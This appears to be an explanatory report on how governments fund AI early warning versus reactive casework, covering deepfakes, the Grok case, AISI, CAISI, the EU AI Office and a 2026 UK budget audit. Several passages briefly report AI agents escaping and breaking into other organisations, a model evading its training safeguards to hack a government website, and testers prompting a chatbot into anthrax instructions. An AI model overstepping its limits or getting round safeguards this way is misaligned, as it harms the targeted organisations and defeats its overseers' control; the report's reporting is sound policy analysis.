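# How governments can fund and protect early warning of AI risks while dealing with present harms

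## What government AI safety bodies do, and the choice they face

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test, study or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Commerce Department has a testing centre known as CAISI, and the European Union has its AI Office. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times. Older regulators, which usually deal with broadcasting, personal data or discrimination, now get AI cases too. Much of this work concerns harm that is already happening, which involves victims, press coverage and deadlines. Governments also want someone to notice dangers that are only beginning to appear, and they often give both jobs to the same organisation.

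### The kinds of work

Early warning is work meant to notice a risk before it does serious harm. It includes horizon scanning, a systematic search for first signs of new risks, including ones nobody is measuring yet. Someone doing it might read hobbyist forums, technical papers and odd complaints without knowing what will turn up. Early warning also includes monitoring, the repeated measurement of chosen indicators, such as the capabilities of new models or the number of reported incidents, to see trends. Because someone has to choose the indicators first, monitoring tends to miss anything nobody thought to measure.

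Reactive work, often called firefighting, means investigating, containing or punishing harm that has already happened. It usually deals with known harms, which are documented and still occurring, such as fraud that uses synthetic voices. An emerging risk is a possible harm for which there are signs but little or no record of damage.

Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people made with software, have gone through all of this. Timothy Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department, dates the first forum for them, on Reddit, to 2 November 2017. It soon drew several thousand visitors. The reporter Samantha Cole recalls in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* that in December she and her editors tracked down the user who had started the craze and published the first in-depth article about it.

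At that stage there was little to count, so only horizon scanning could have caught the problem. Two details were more telling than the number of videos. By mid-January 2018, forum members had built a program called FakeApp that let people without technical skill make their own. VICE's *The toxic online culture of AI assisted porn* reported that users had also moved on from film stars to former girlfriends and other private citizens. A government scanner who connected these details could have written a one-page note that month warning that anyone would soon be able to make such videos of anyone. Reddit closed the forum, an early piece of reactive work covered in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*, but the ban did nothing about the software.

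Monitoring becomes possible once people know what they are looking for. In a late example, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, from the week of 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, though the 2% is rough because an AI model judged the ages. The study covered only one week. The same count made every month from, say, early 2025 would have shown when such images began to increase.

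The incident led to a surge, a sudden rise in reactive work. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later it described its staff as "working round the clock" on the case. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and the UK's data protection regulator did so on 3 February. On 6 February it became a crime in the UK to create such images or ask for them; sharing them, or threatening to, was already a crime. In September Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content took effect on 2 December (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

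Just over eight years passed between the Reddit forum and Ofcom's first contact with X, so there was plenty of lead time, the time between a warning and the harm it warned of. It would be unfair to make too much of this, because most strange forums of 2017 came to nothing, and anyone scanning for risks would have had a great many to choose from. The women in the first videos were also already victims, so only mass use was still emerging in 2018. Still, a widely read magazine had published the warning, which shows that noticing a risk is not enough to get a government to act on it.

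### Who does what, and with what powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government hoped that the institute's tests would "act as an early warning system". These tests, known as evaluations, are mostly of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In one session that The New York Times watched, four specialists sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute tests models before and after their release and briefs policymakers on what it finds.

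AISI is not a regulator and cannot block a release. It sees unreleased models only if their developers let it, and even that access can be interrupted. The Trump administration for a time barred testing bodies outside the US from new American models, though AISI's testing had resumed by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI therefore mainly monitors, with some horizon scanning through its research. It is also starting to take on reactive work. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister gave it a part in working out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

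The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does similar testing for the US government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of foreign systems. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

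This monitoring is fairly narrow. The list directs staff to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which leaves no obvious place for a search for risks that nobody can demonstrate yet. The list also omits complaints from the public. The centre cannot compel anyone, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had also stopped publishing its research. Any warning it now produces therefore stays inside government.

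The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the versatile systems underneath most chatbots and agents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers to compel developers that the office gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also start an evaluation after a "qualified alert" from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, which gives early warning a legal route to action.

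How much early warning the office provides depends on how it uses these powers. Christoph contrasts sending routine information requests to every developer that signed the EU's code of practice with waiting until something goes wrong. The office sent its first binding requests on 29 August. Some asked about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and more than 30 others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That start looks fairly routine, but in October the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations during the summer. It now plans formal proceedings against both, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU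 Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The office's remit also covers everyday harms. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists sexually explicit material and fake videos alongside cyber threats to public infrastructure, and describes new channels for whistleblowers and users to report illegal conduct.

Ordinary regulators deal with AI where it falls under a law they already enforce. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, can order firms to hand over information and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom's case page for the Grok affair, describes these powers. The case was still open in October. But the Act mostly does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes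 for one user without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. Ofcom therefore announced in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could examine whether the makers of the same product had processed personal data lawfully and built in proper safeguards. An equality regulator, such as Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, would get involved if, for example, a hiring tool treated one group of applicants worse than another. In the EU, national authorities enforce the AI Act for most systems that the AI Office does not oversee.

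These regulators' AI work tends to start from a complaint or a press report. Some of the early warning depends on the companies. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, and part of Ofcom's case is about whether X did so adequately. A regulator that relies on such assessments will mostly learn about the risks that firms thought or cared to look for.

### One set of specialists

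Early warning and reactive work often need the same few people, even though they can look like separate functions on an organisation chart. Someone who can tell whether a new model would help to plan a cyberattack is also the person a minister wants advice from when an AI agent has got into a company's network. AISI is testing new frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while it helps to plan the response to agent incidents. At the AI Office, judging a developer's safety testing takes much the same expertise as reading the developer's account of what went wrong in July, so work on that account leaves staff less time for the next model.

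Suppose a body has ten specialists, five on early warning and five on cases, and a serious incident takes four of the early-warning staff for three months. The body may look busier than ever because all ten people are still working, but early warning loses 12 of its 60 person-months for the year, and one person does all of it for that quarter. Some of that loss is permanent, because the team can still test a model after its release but cannot recover the chance to test it before the public gets it.

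Governments can't easily solve this by hiring at short notice. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many of them had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. One option is to give the urgent work to another body. The UK's 2026 Budget partly did this by setting up a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported. The new unit will presumably try to recruit the same sort of people.

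Time spent on casework is not always lost to early warning, because casework can uncover problems nobody was looking for. While investigating X over Grok, Ofcom found that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography without proving their age. This had little to do with the reports that started the case, and X fixed it. Such findings are a benefit of casework and a reason not to separate the two kinds of work completely. But Ofcom found this fault at a company it was already investigating, and casework is unlikely to find most emerging risks because it follows complaints, which those risks prompt rarely or not at all.

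### Timing is not severity

Whether a harm has started is a separate question from how bad it is, but people arguing over how to divide this effort often conflate the two. They treat today's harms as small and assume that only future ones could be catastrophic.

Present harms and emerging risks both vary in severity. AI-made sexual images of children are a grave present harm, while a chatbot that fails to tell its users it is a machine usually does little harm. Some emerging risks would be catastrophic, such as a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Others are modest but still worth knowing about, such as the possibility that shopping agents might learn to nudge people towards slightly more expensive goods.

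Official documents also group risks in ways that don't follow the two distinctions. AISI's founding paper acknowledges that some risks already harm people while the existence of others is disputed, and its first list of things to test included bias and damage to privacy alongside loss of human control over AI. The EU's category of "systemic risks" is based on scale, and covers chemical and biological incidents, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, whether or not these have begun.

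Mixing the two up leads to bad decisions. A government that uses early warning only for catastrophes would have ignored the Reddit forum in 2017, because a few thousand people swapping fake videos did not threaten national security. A government that considers present harms less serious can easily neglect people who are badly hurt. Governments can also make the opposite mistake of ranking a danger low because it has not yet caused a disaster. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI argues in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that regulators might reasonably start with cyber risks, but should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot".

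So the case for early warning cannot rest on the claim that future harms matter more than present ones. Only some do, and Ofcom cannot tell the women in those pictures to wait while it studies what might come next. But before the next surge arrives, a government can decide how to arrange money, posts and duties to keep early warning work going while it deals with present harms.

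## Why urgent cases take staff and money from early warning

When an incident takes four specialists off early warning for three months, the loss is limited if they return afterwards, but research on companies suggests that they often don't. Political scientists have also studied why the people who control public budgets prefer to spend on visible problems. None of this research was about AI, and some of it applies better than the rest.

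### How firefighting becomes permanent

In *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, Repenning (2001) simulated a company that launches one new product a year. Each product takes two years, one for preparatory work, such as finding out what customers want, and one for design and testing. The same engineers do both jobs, so they always have one product close to launch and another a year behind it. When time is short, they put the product close to launch first. Repenning took this rule from studies of real firms, where one project manager said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

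What connects one year to the next is the chance of getting a design task wrong:

P(s) = a + b × (1 − f(s − 1))

Here P(s) is the probability of an error in year s, and f(s − 1) is the share of preparatory work that the engineers finished the year before. Preparation can remove part b of the error rate but not part a. If the engineers skip preparation this year, next year's product has more faults. Fixing them takes more hours, which leaves even less time to prepare the product after that.

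Repenning then gave the company a single heavy year. With 20% more tasks than usual, preparation suffered but recovered once the workload returned to normal. With 25% more, it never recovered, even after the workload returned to normal, and the company ended up doing hardly any preparation and launching worse products every year. The outcome depends on whether preparation falls below a tipping point. In one of Repenning's examples, a firm that finishes 60% of its preparation finishes about 70% the next year and almost 95% the year after, while a firm that finishes 40% drops to about 25% and keeps falling.

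Those percentages depend on the numbers Repenning put in, so they don't establish 20% as a safe limit for a government agency. The conditions for the trap are more useful. With C preparatory tasks, D design tasks and a yearly capacity of K tasks, the company has a tipping point when K lies between C + D/(1 − a) and D/(1 − a − b). These are the yearly workloads, including repeats of failed tasks, after full preparation and after none. A company with more capacity than that recovers from any temporary shock, while one with less slides into firefighting even without a shock. If preparation takes more hours than it saves, there is no trap. Within the range, the busier the engineers are in a normal year, the smaller the shock that pushes them into firefighting, so Repenning recommends keeping some spare capacity.

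*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman blame rounds of cost cutting that began in the 1970s. Managers had to repair whatever broke, so they cut spending on planned maintenance, and then more equipment broke. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern the capability trap.

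Managers can stay in this trap for years because the first results of cutting corners look good. In an example from the same article, a manager needs six more hours of output per person each week and puts pressure on the staff. They gain two of the hours by taking shorter breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The manager sees only the six-hour gain, decides that people had been slacking, and overestimates what pressure can achieve by a factor of three. A minister could easily make the same mistake about an AI agency. If the agency gets through a surge with no extra staff, it will seem to have had spare staff all along, and it may be a year or two before anyone misses the scanning it dropped.

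Moving from urgent repairs to prevention costs money before it saves any. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months of a programme to prevent breakdowns. Pump failures eventually fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. At the Du Pont plants that adopted a similar programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants without it they rose by 7%. The plants that signed up may already have had keener managers, so the programme might not explain the whole difference.

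A later conference paper, *The Capability Trap*, suggests that the same problem lies behind child abuse, the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minnesota and the troubles of US health care. These examples are closer to the work of government than a refinery is. But a refinery's maintenance crews prevent breakdowns in their own pumps, whereas an AI agency mostly deals with faults in products that other people make. Its scanning therefore reduces its later workload only if somebody acts on the warning.

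### A team of 30

A small calculation shows when a government team would be in the trap. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that a team has 30 people, with u of them on reactive work and the other s = 30 − u on scanning. The reactive work that arrives next year, measured in posts, is

u′ = B − k × s

where B is the load the team would face if nobody had scanned, and k is the number of reactive posts that one scanning post saves a year later.

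For example, one team might have k = 1.5 and B = 36, and another k = 0.5 and B = 24. Both stay at 18 people on reactive work and 12 on scanning until an incident raises the reactive load to 20.

| Year | Reactive posts needed (k = 1.5) | Left for scanning | Reactive posts needed (k = 0.5) | Left for scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
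| 4 | 24.75 | 5.25 | 18.25 | 11.75 |
| 5 | 28.1 | 1.9 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
| 6 | 33.2 | 0 | 18.1 | 11.9 |

In the first team, scanning stops in year 6, and in year 7 the load reaches 36 posts, six more than the team has. In the second team, the same shock fades. Each year multiplies the load's distance from 18 by k, so the trap exists only if k is greater than 1, meaning that one scanning post saves more than one reactive post later. This is close to Repenning's condition that preparation must save more hours than it takes.

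If the first team is in the trap, acting early takes far fewer extra staff. Two temporary staff in year 1 would keep 12 people scanning, and the load would return to 18 the next year. Once scanning has stopped and the load is 36, the team would need 48 people to put 12 back on scanning, so the government would have to find 18 extra people for a year instead of two people.

The model is crude. With k = 1.5, it predicts that a slightly quiet year would start the opposite spiral and eventually eliminate reactive work, which is implausible. In reality, additional scanning presumably saves less as a team does more of it.

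It also treats B as fixed, which matters more here. Suppose that in the second team B rises permanently from 24 to 28 because more people are using AI and more things go wrong. Reactive work then rises from 18 posts to 22, 24 and 25, and settles at 26. That leaves four people scanning, so early warning has lost two-thirds of its staff even though this team was never in a trap. Steady growth in incidents might be a bigger danger to early warning than the spiral.

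Nobody has measured k for AI. It could well be below 1 for a single team, because governments ignore many warnings and the savings often go to other organisations. If AISI finds a flaw that a developer fixes before release, the work saved may be at Ofcom, at a cyber agency or in another country. For a whole government, k could be above 1 even if it is below 1 for each team. Because k only counts staff time, a low k is no reason to close the scanning team. Someone on that team who saves half a reactive post might also prevent a great deal of harm.

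### Why legislators wait for complaints

Agencies also answer to politicians, who have their own reasons to care more about today's cases. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress can supervise agencies, as Magazinnik (2020) explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then waits for them to raise the alarm.

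McCubbins and Schwartz assume that members of Congress want to be re-elected, and so want credit for solving problems and as little blame as possible. If so, fire alarms serve them better than patrols. On patrol, members spend time on matters that no voter has noticed. When they respond to a complaint, they help someone who will be grateful, and the groups that complain do most of the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz meant this as a defence of Congress, which in their view keeps agencies accountable with very little effort.

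This argument is about incentives, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is, but later descriptions of oversight fit it fairly well. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as a response to something going badly wrong in the executive branch, usually with headlines. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023), which draws partly on conversations with current and former legislative and executive staff, treats oversight as a way for legislators to claim credit and take positions as well as to gather information.

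Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, suits known harms such as the Grok pictures better than emerging risks, which prompt few or no complaints. If the politicians who oversee an agency ask mainly about complaints, the agency will probably put its best people on complaints. This is an inference, since McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about Congress, not about how agencies assign staff.

The system doesn't have to be late, however, if people who learn of dangers early can report them. The EU's AI Office can receive alerts from its Scientific Panel and reports from whistleblowers, and both groups might know about a danger before it harms anyone.

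### What voters reward

If politicians neglect prevention because it wins no votes, election results should show it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined county election results with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election.

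Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

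Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Because damage far exceeded preparedness spending, this amounts to $7.37 saved per dollar spent in a single four-year cycle. The saving rises to about $15 when later years are counted, assuming a 4% interest rate and protection that declines by 6% a year.

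The saving is probably real, but the $15 figure is very uncertain, because Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37 estimate. The $15 is also an average over everything the government funded, so the next dollar would save less if officials chose the most urgent projects first. Nothing in the study shows how much a dollar of AI early warning would save.

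The reason voters ignored preparedness is less clear. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from spending on shared needs such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. Voters may simply have liked getting money. If so, the finding applies less well to AI than it first appears to, because investigating a chatbot doesn't give voters money either.

More encouragingly, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found in two large national surveys that large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even at the cost of higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates who provided it. They also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention, partly because officials wrongly think nobody cares and so don't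 publicise it.

The two studies can both be right, because people may be more generous in a survey than when they vote for a president with many other issues in mind. If Gilens and colleagues are right about publicity, a government could address the problem by having its early-warning team publish what it finds and what happens as a result. Ministers could then take credit for the team's work, which is much harder when everything is secret.

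### The workload of 2026

The year started with Ofcom's staff working long hours on Grok, and urgent work kept arriving.

In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to test it, and released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times. This was monitoring rather than emergency response, though the developer's announcement set the date. It may have taken little of the institute's staff time. If 15 people had worked on it for all six days, that would be 90 working days, less than half a year's work for one person, in an organisation of roughly 100. A single rushed evaluation disrupts other work only slightly, but several a year, each with follow-up questions from ministers,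 would disrupt it much more.

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for developers. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the subject came up at a congressional hearing the next day. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

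On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect them after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites depend on. The discovery created urgent work because defenders had to act before attackers could use the flaws.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that Burnham gave no breakdown. Some of the rise may come from organisations being quicker to blame AI after the PHP scare, and a report is not the same as a successful attack. These doubts matter less for the centre's workload, because someone has to read the reports either way. Burnham also said that the government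 was treating a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, as AI-enabled.

Urgent work therefore grew, at least in the UK, but whether it took people away from early warning is much less certain. None of these accounts describes a specialist leaving a scanning project to work on an incident, or a test delayed because of one. The diversion is an inference from the small number of specialists and from what happened in other fields. The US Forest Service, for example, for years covered the cost of bad fire seasons with money meant for other work, including prevention. The inference is reasonable, but confirming it for AI would take timesheets or a list of postponed projects.

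### Crises also bring money

There is also evidence that urgent cases can attract funding. On 24 October, two days after the PHP shutdowns, the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, a third of the £360 million that The New York Times had earlier reported as the institute's total backing. Officials are unlikely to have put this together in two days, with the Budget already due on 28 October. The summer's incidents are a likelier influence, and The Straits Times links the plans to concern that had built up over recent months.

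The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Crises can therefore fund early warning as well as emergency response, even for a different risk, since most of the year's alarms were about hacking. AI also received more political attention. Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself, which should help warnings reach the top of government faster.

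In the US the evidence is weaker. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then still called CAISI, received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. At the July hearing Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to establish the centre in law, cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that its work was urgent. His bill provided $20 million a year, but he thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. The attack strengthened his case for more money but did not prompt it, since he had already proposed $100 million at a committee session the month before. He had withdrawn that amendment because nobody could say exactly what the centre would need.

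Hiring also takes time once new money is available, because private firms can easily outbid the government for candidates, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same hearing. Funding announced in late October did little to help anyone dealing with November's reports. Until the new staff arrive, the existing specialists have to handle the incidents, and they will probably have to interview and train the new hires too.

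## Counting how money and staff are divided now

Budget documents rarely show how much a government spends on early warning, because they list money by organisation or programme, and most AI bodies do several kinds of work under one heading. To find out whether responding to incidents is taking money and staff away from early warning, someone has to manually sort spending and posts by type of work, then repeat the count a year later.

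### How to do the count

Five categories are enough for counting money and staff: scanning, monitoring, reactive work, defences and research. Scanning and monitoring together make up early warning. Defences, such as software repairs and vaccines, make attacks and accidents less likely to cause harm, or reduce the harm they cause. Research produces knowledge or methods, such as better ways to test models, without watching for a particular danger.

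1. Decide which bodies and which year the audit covers. Decide also whether "early warning" means warning of risks from AI or any warning system that uses AI, because this choice can change the answer more than any other.
2. List every budget line and every post, including vacancies, contractors and staff on loan. Beside each sum, note the period it covers, whether the money is new and which larger total it belongs to.
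3. Where nearly all of a line goes on one kind of work, put it in that category. Go by what people did over the past year.
4. Split the remaining lines by staff time.
5. Add up early warning twice. The low figure includes only what clearly belongs, and the high figure includes everything that could reasonably belong. Report both, and name the lines that cause the gap.

Splitting by staff time takes the most effort. Staff can go through a full year of their calendars and assign each half-day to a category. A shorter sample can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a team of 20 model testers works 46 weeks a year. All of them test new models, which counts as monitoring, for 34 weeks. For the remaining 12 weeks, 15 of them deal with an incident while the other five keep testing. Over the year, the team spends 740 of its 920 person-weeks, or about 80%, on monitoring. An auditor who sampled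 only a month before the incident would report 100%, while one who sampled a month during it would report 25%.

People may also describe their work in whatever way they think will protect their budget. Asking to see what they produced, such as a test report or a case file, is a reasonable check.

Counting cases is easier than counting staff hours but much less useful. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in its latest year, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. One of those 80 could easily have taken more staff time than a hundred of the less serious reports.

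### Why job titles mislead

A model tester might spend one week running the team's standard tests on a new model before its release, which is monitoring. The next week, after an AI agent breaks out of a company's test environment, the same tester might run nearly the same tests on that agent's model to find out how the agent escaped, which is reactive work. The tester's job title and software are the same in both weeks, so the auditor has to ask what prompted each test and what the result was for.

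AISI's work on Anthropic's Mythos model shows how quickly testing can lead to other work. In April, when it tested the model, the institute was also working directly with a range of companies on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *security ministers speech to cyberuk 2026* (2026). If that meant helping them close security holes, it was defence, and probably urgent. An organisation chart would not reveal this change, because it would show the same people in the same team throughout.

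AISI also has staff who work on known harms. In February 2025 it gained a criminal misuse team to research crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes a £5 million AISI grant programme, opened the following month, that offers outside researchers up to £200,000 per project. Most of those grants should be counted as research. Counting all of AISI's money as early warning would therefore overstate early-warning spending, though it is hard to say by how much.

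Programme names can be just as misleading, and sorting by name would put both of the following services under early warning. The NCSC's Early Warning service sent organisations more than 50 million matched security events in 12 months. These notices are useful, but they concern particular networks, so they are closer to defence or reactive work than to a search for new kinds of risk. The government also has a central "vulnerability-monitoring" service. Infosecurity Magazine reports its best-known result, which is that it helped to cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

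### The British package of October 2026

The British government announced five large sums for AI security in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four of them:

- £120 million for AISI
- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative
- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
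- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences

The Budget four days later added £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit. The five sums come to £455 million.

Several other published totals overlap. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) gives a combined total of £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre. On Budget day the cyber total rose to £154 million, Professional Security reported. The extra £24 million is almost certainly the money for hospitals, schools, local authorities and other public services that *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists separately. Adding £130 million to £154 million would therefore count £130 million twice.

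*Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, gives a figure of more than £415 million for AI security. This is the total of the Treasury's four sums without the agentic unit, so it already includes the £130 million.

The biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for a new laboratory, but Paul's headline, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, gives three times that amount. The other £200 million is the maximum support from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Treasury describes as credits for using AI models. The government cannot pay scientists with these credits, so an audit of public spending should leave them out.

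It is harder to establish what period each sum covers. The Treasury's announcement gives no period for its four AI security sums, although it spreads £23 million for the AI Economics Institute over three years. TechUK describes the £60 million as paying for the "first phase" of the five-year Cyber Shield programme, so that money may not last as long as the rest. If, for illustration, it lasted one year and the other four sums lasted three, the Cyber Shield would take 31% of the first year's spending, compared with 13% of the whole package. The Treasury would have to say how much it expects to spend each year before anyone could use these sums to compare years.

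With that caveat, the five lines can be sorted as follows. The splits within lines are illustrative because nobody outside government has the staff records needed to calculate them accurately.

| Line | Total (£m) | Early warning, low (£m) | Early warning, high (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Biosecurity initiative | 165 | 0 | 132.5 |
| Vulnerability centre | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Cyber Shield | 60 | 0 | 0 |
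| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| All five | 455 | 60 (13%) | 342.5 (75%) |

The Treasury says AISI's money will support testing, research and technical standards. The low figure includes half of this money, the share assumed to go on early warning, and the high figure includes all of it. If the true share were a quarter, the low figure for the whole package would fall from 13% to 7%.

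Almost half of the gap between the low and high figures comes from how the biosecurity money is counted. The laboratory gives early warning of disease. That would be early warning of an AI risk only if someone had used AI to make the pathogen, and even then the laboratory might detect it only after its release. Testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen should give more lead time. The low figure therefore leaves the laboratory out. The high figure includes the laboratory and half of the remaining £65 million, because that money pays for both disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and countermeasures are clearly defences.

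The vulnerability centre is hard to classify. Searching the country's systems for weaknesses is repeated measurement, so it resembles monitoring. But the point of finding a flaw is to fix it, and according to Professional Security, the centre is meant to help both to understand and to reduce the country's exposure. The Cyber Shield is easier to classify because it is an automated defence, which is too different from early warning to count as such.

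Koopman says the agentic unit will monitor rogue agents and respond to incidents, while Professional Security says it will "investigate and respond", which sounds purely reactive. The low figure assumes the second description is right, and the high figure assumes an even split between monitoring and response. Once the unit has been running for a year, its timesheets should show how staff divide their time.

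Most of the spread between 13% and 75% depends on which kinds of warning are counted. Counting only warnings of risks from AI excludes the vulnerability centre and the biosecurity initiative, which narrows the range to 13–31%. That range is the better one for an AI agency to report, though a minister responsible for national resilience might reasonably prefer the wider definition. If either quotes the other's figures, they should say which definition the figures are based on.

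The result would also change if the funding periods differed in length. If the Cyber Shield's money lasted one year and everything else lasted three, the first-year range would be 10–60% on the wider definition.

None of the official descriptions of these five lines mentions horizon scanning, though some of AISI's research probably includes it. Even if a government spent three-quarters of a package on early warning, on the generous count, it could still have hardly anyone doing horizon scanning. The audit should therefore give a separate figure for scanning.

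Some relevant money is also outside the security section of the announcement. The AI Economics Institute will study how AI affects jobs and living standards. If large job losses count as an emerging risk, part of its work is monitoring. The Treasury separately mentions £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs. This may include the institute's £23 million, so an auditor would need to ask before adding them together.

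The package also covers only additions to existing budgets, so it shows little about how those budgets are divided. A government could put a generous share of new money into early warning while its established teams did almost no work on it.

### Comparing Britain, the US and the EU

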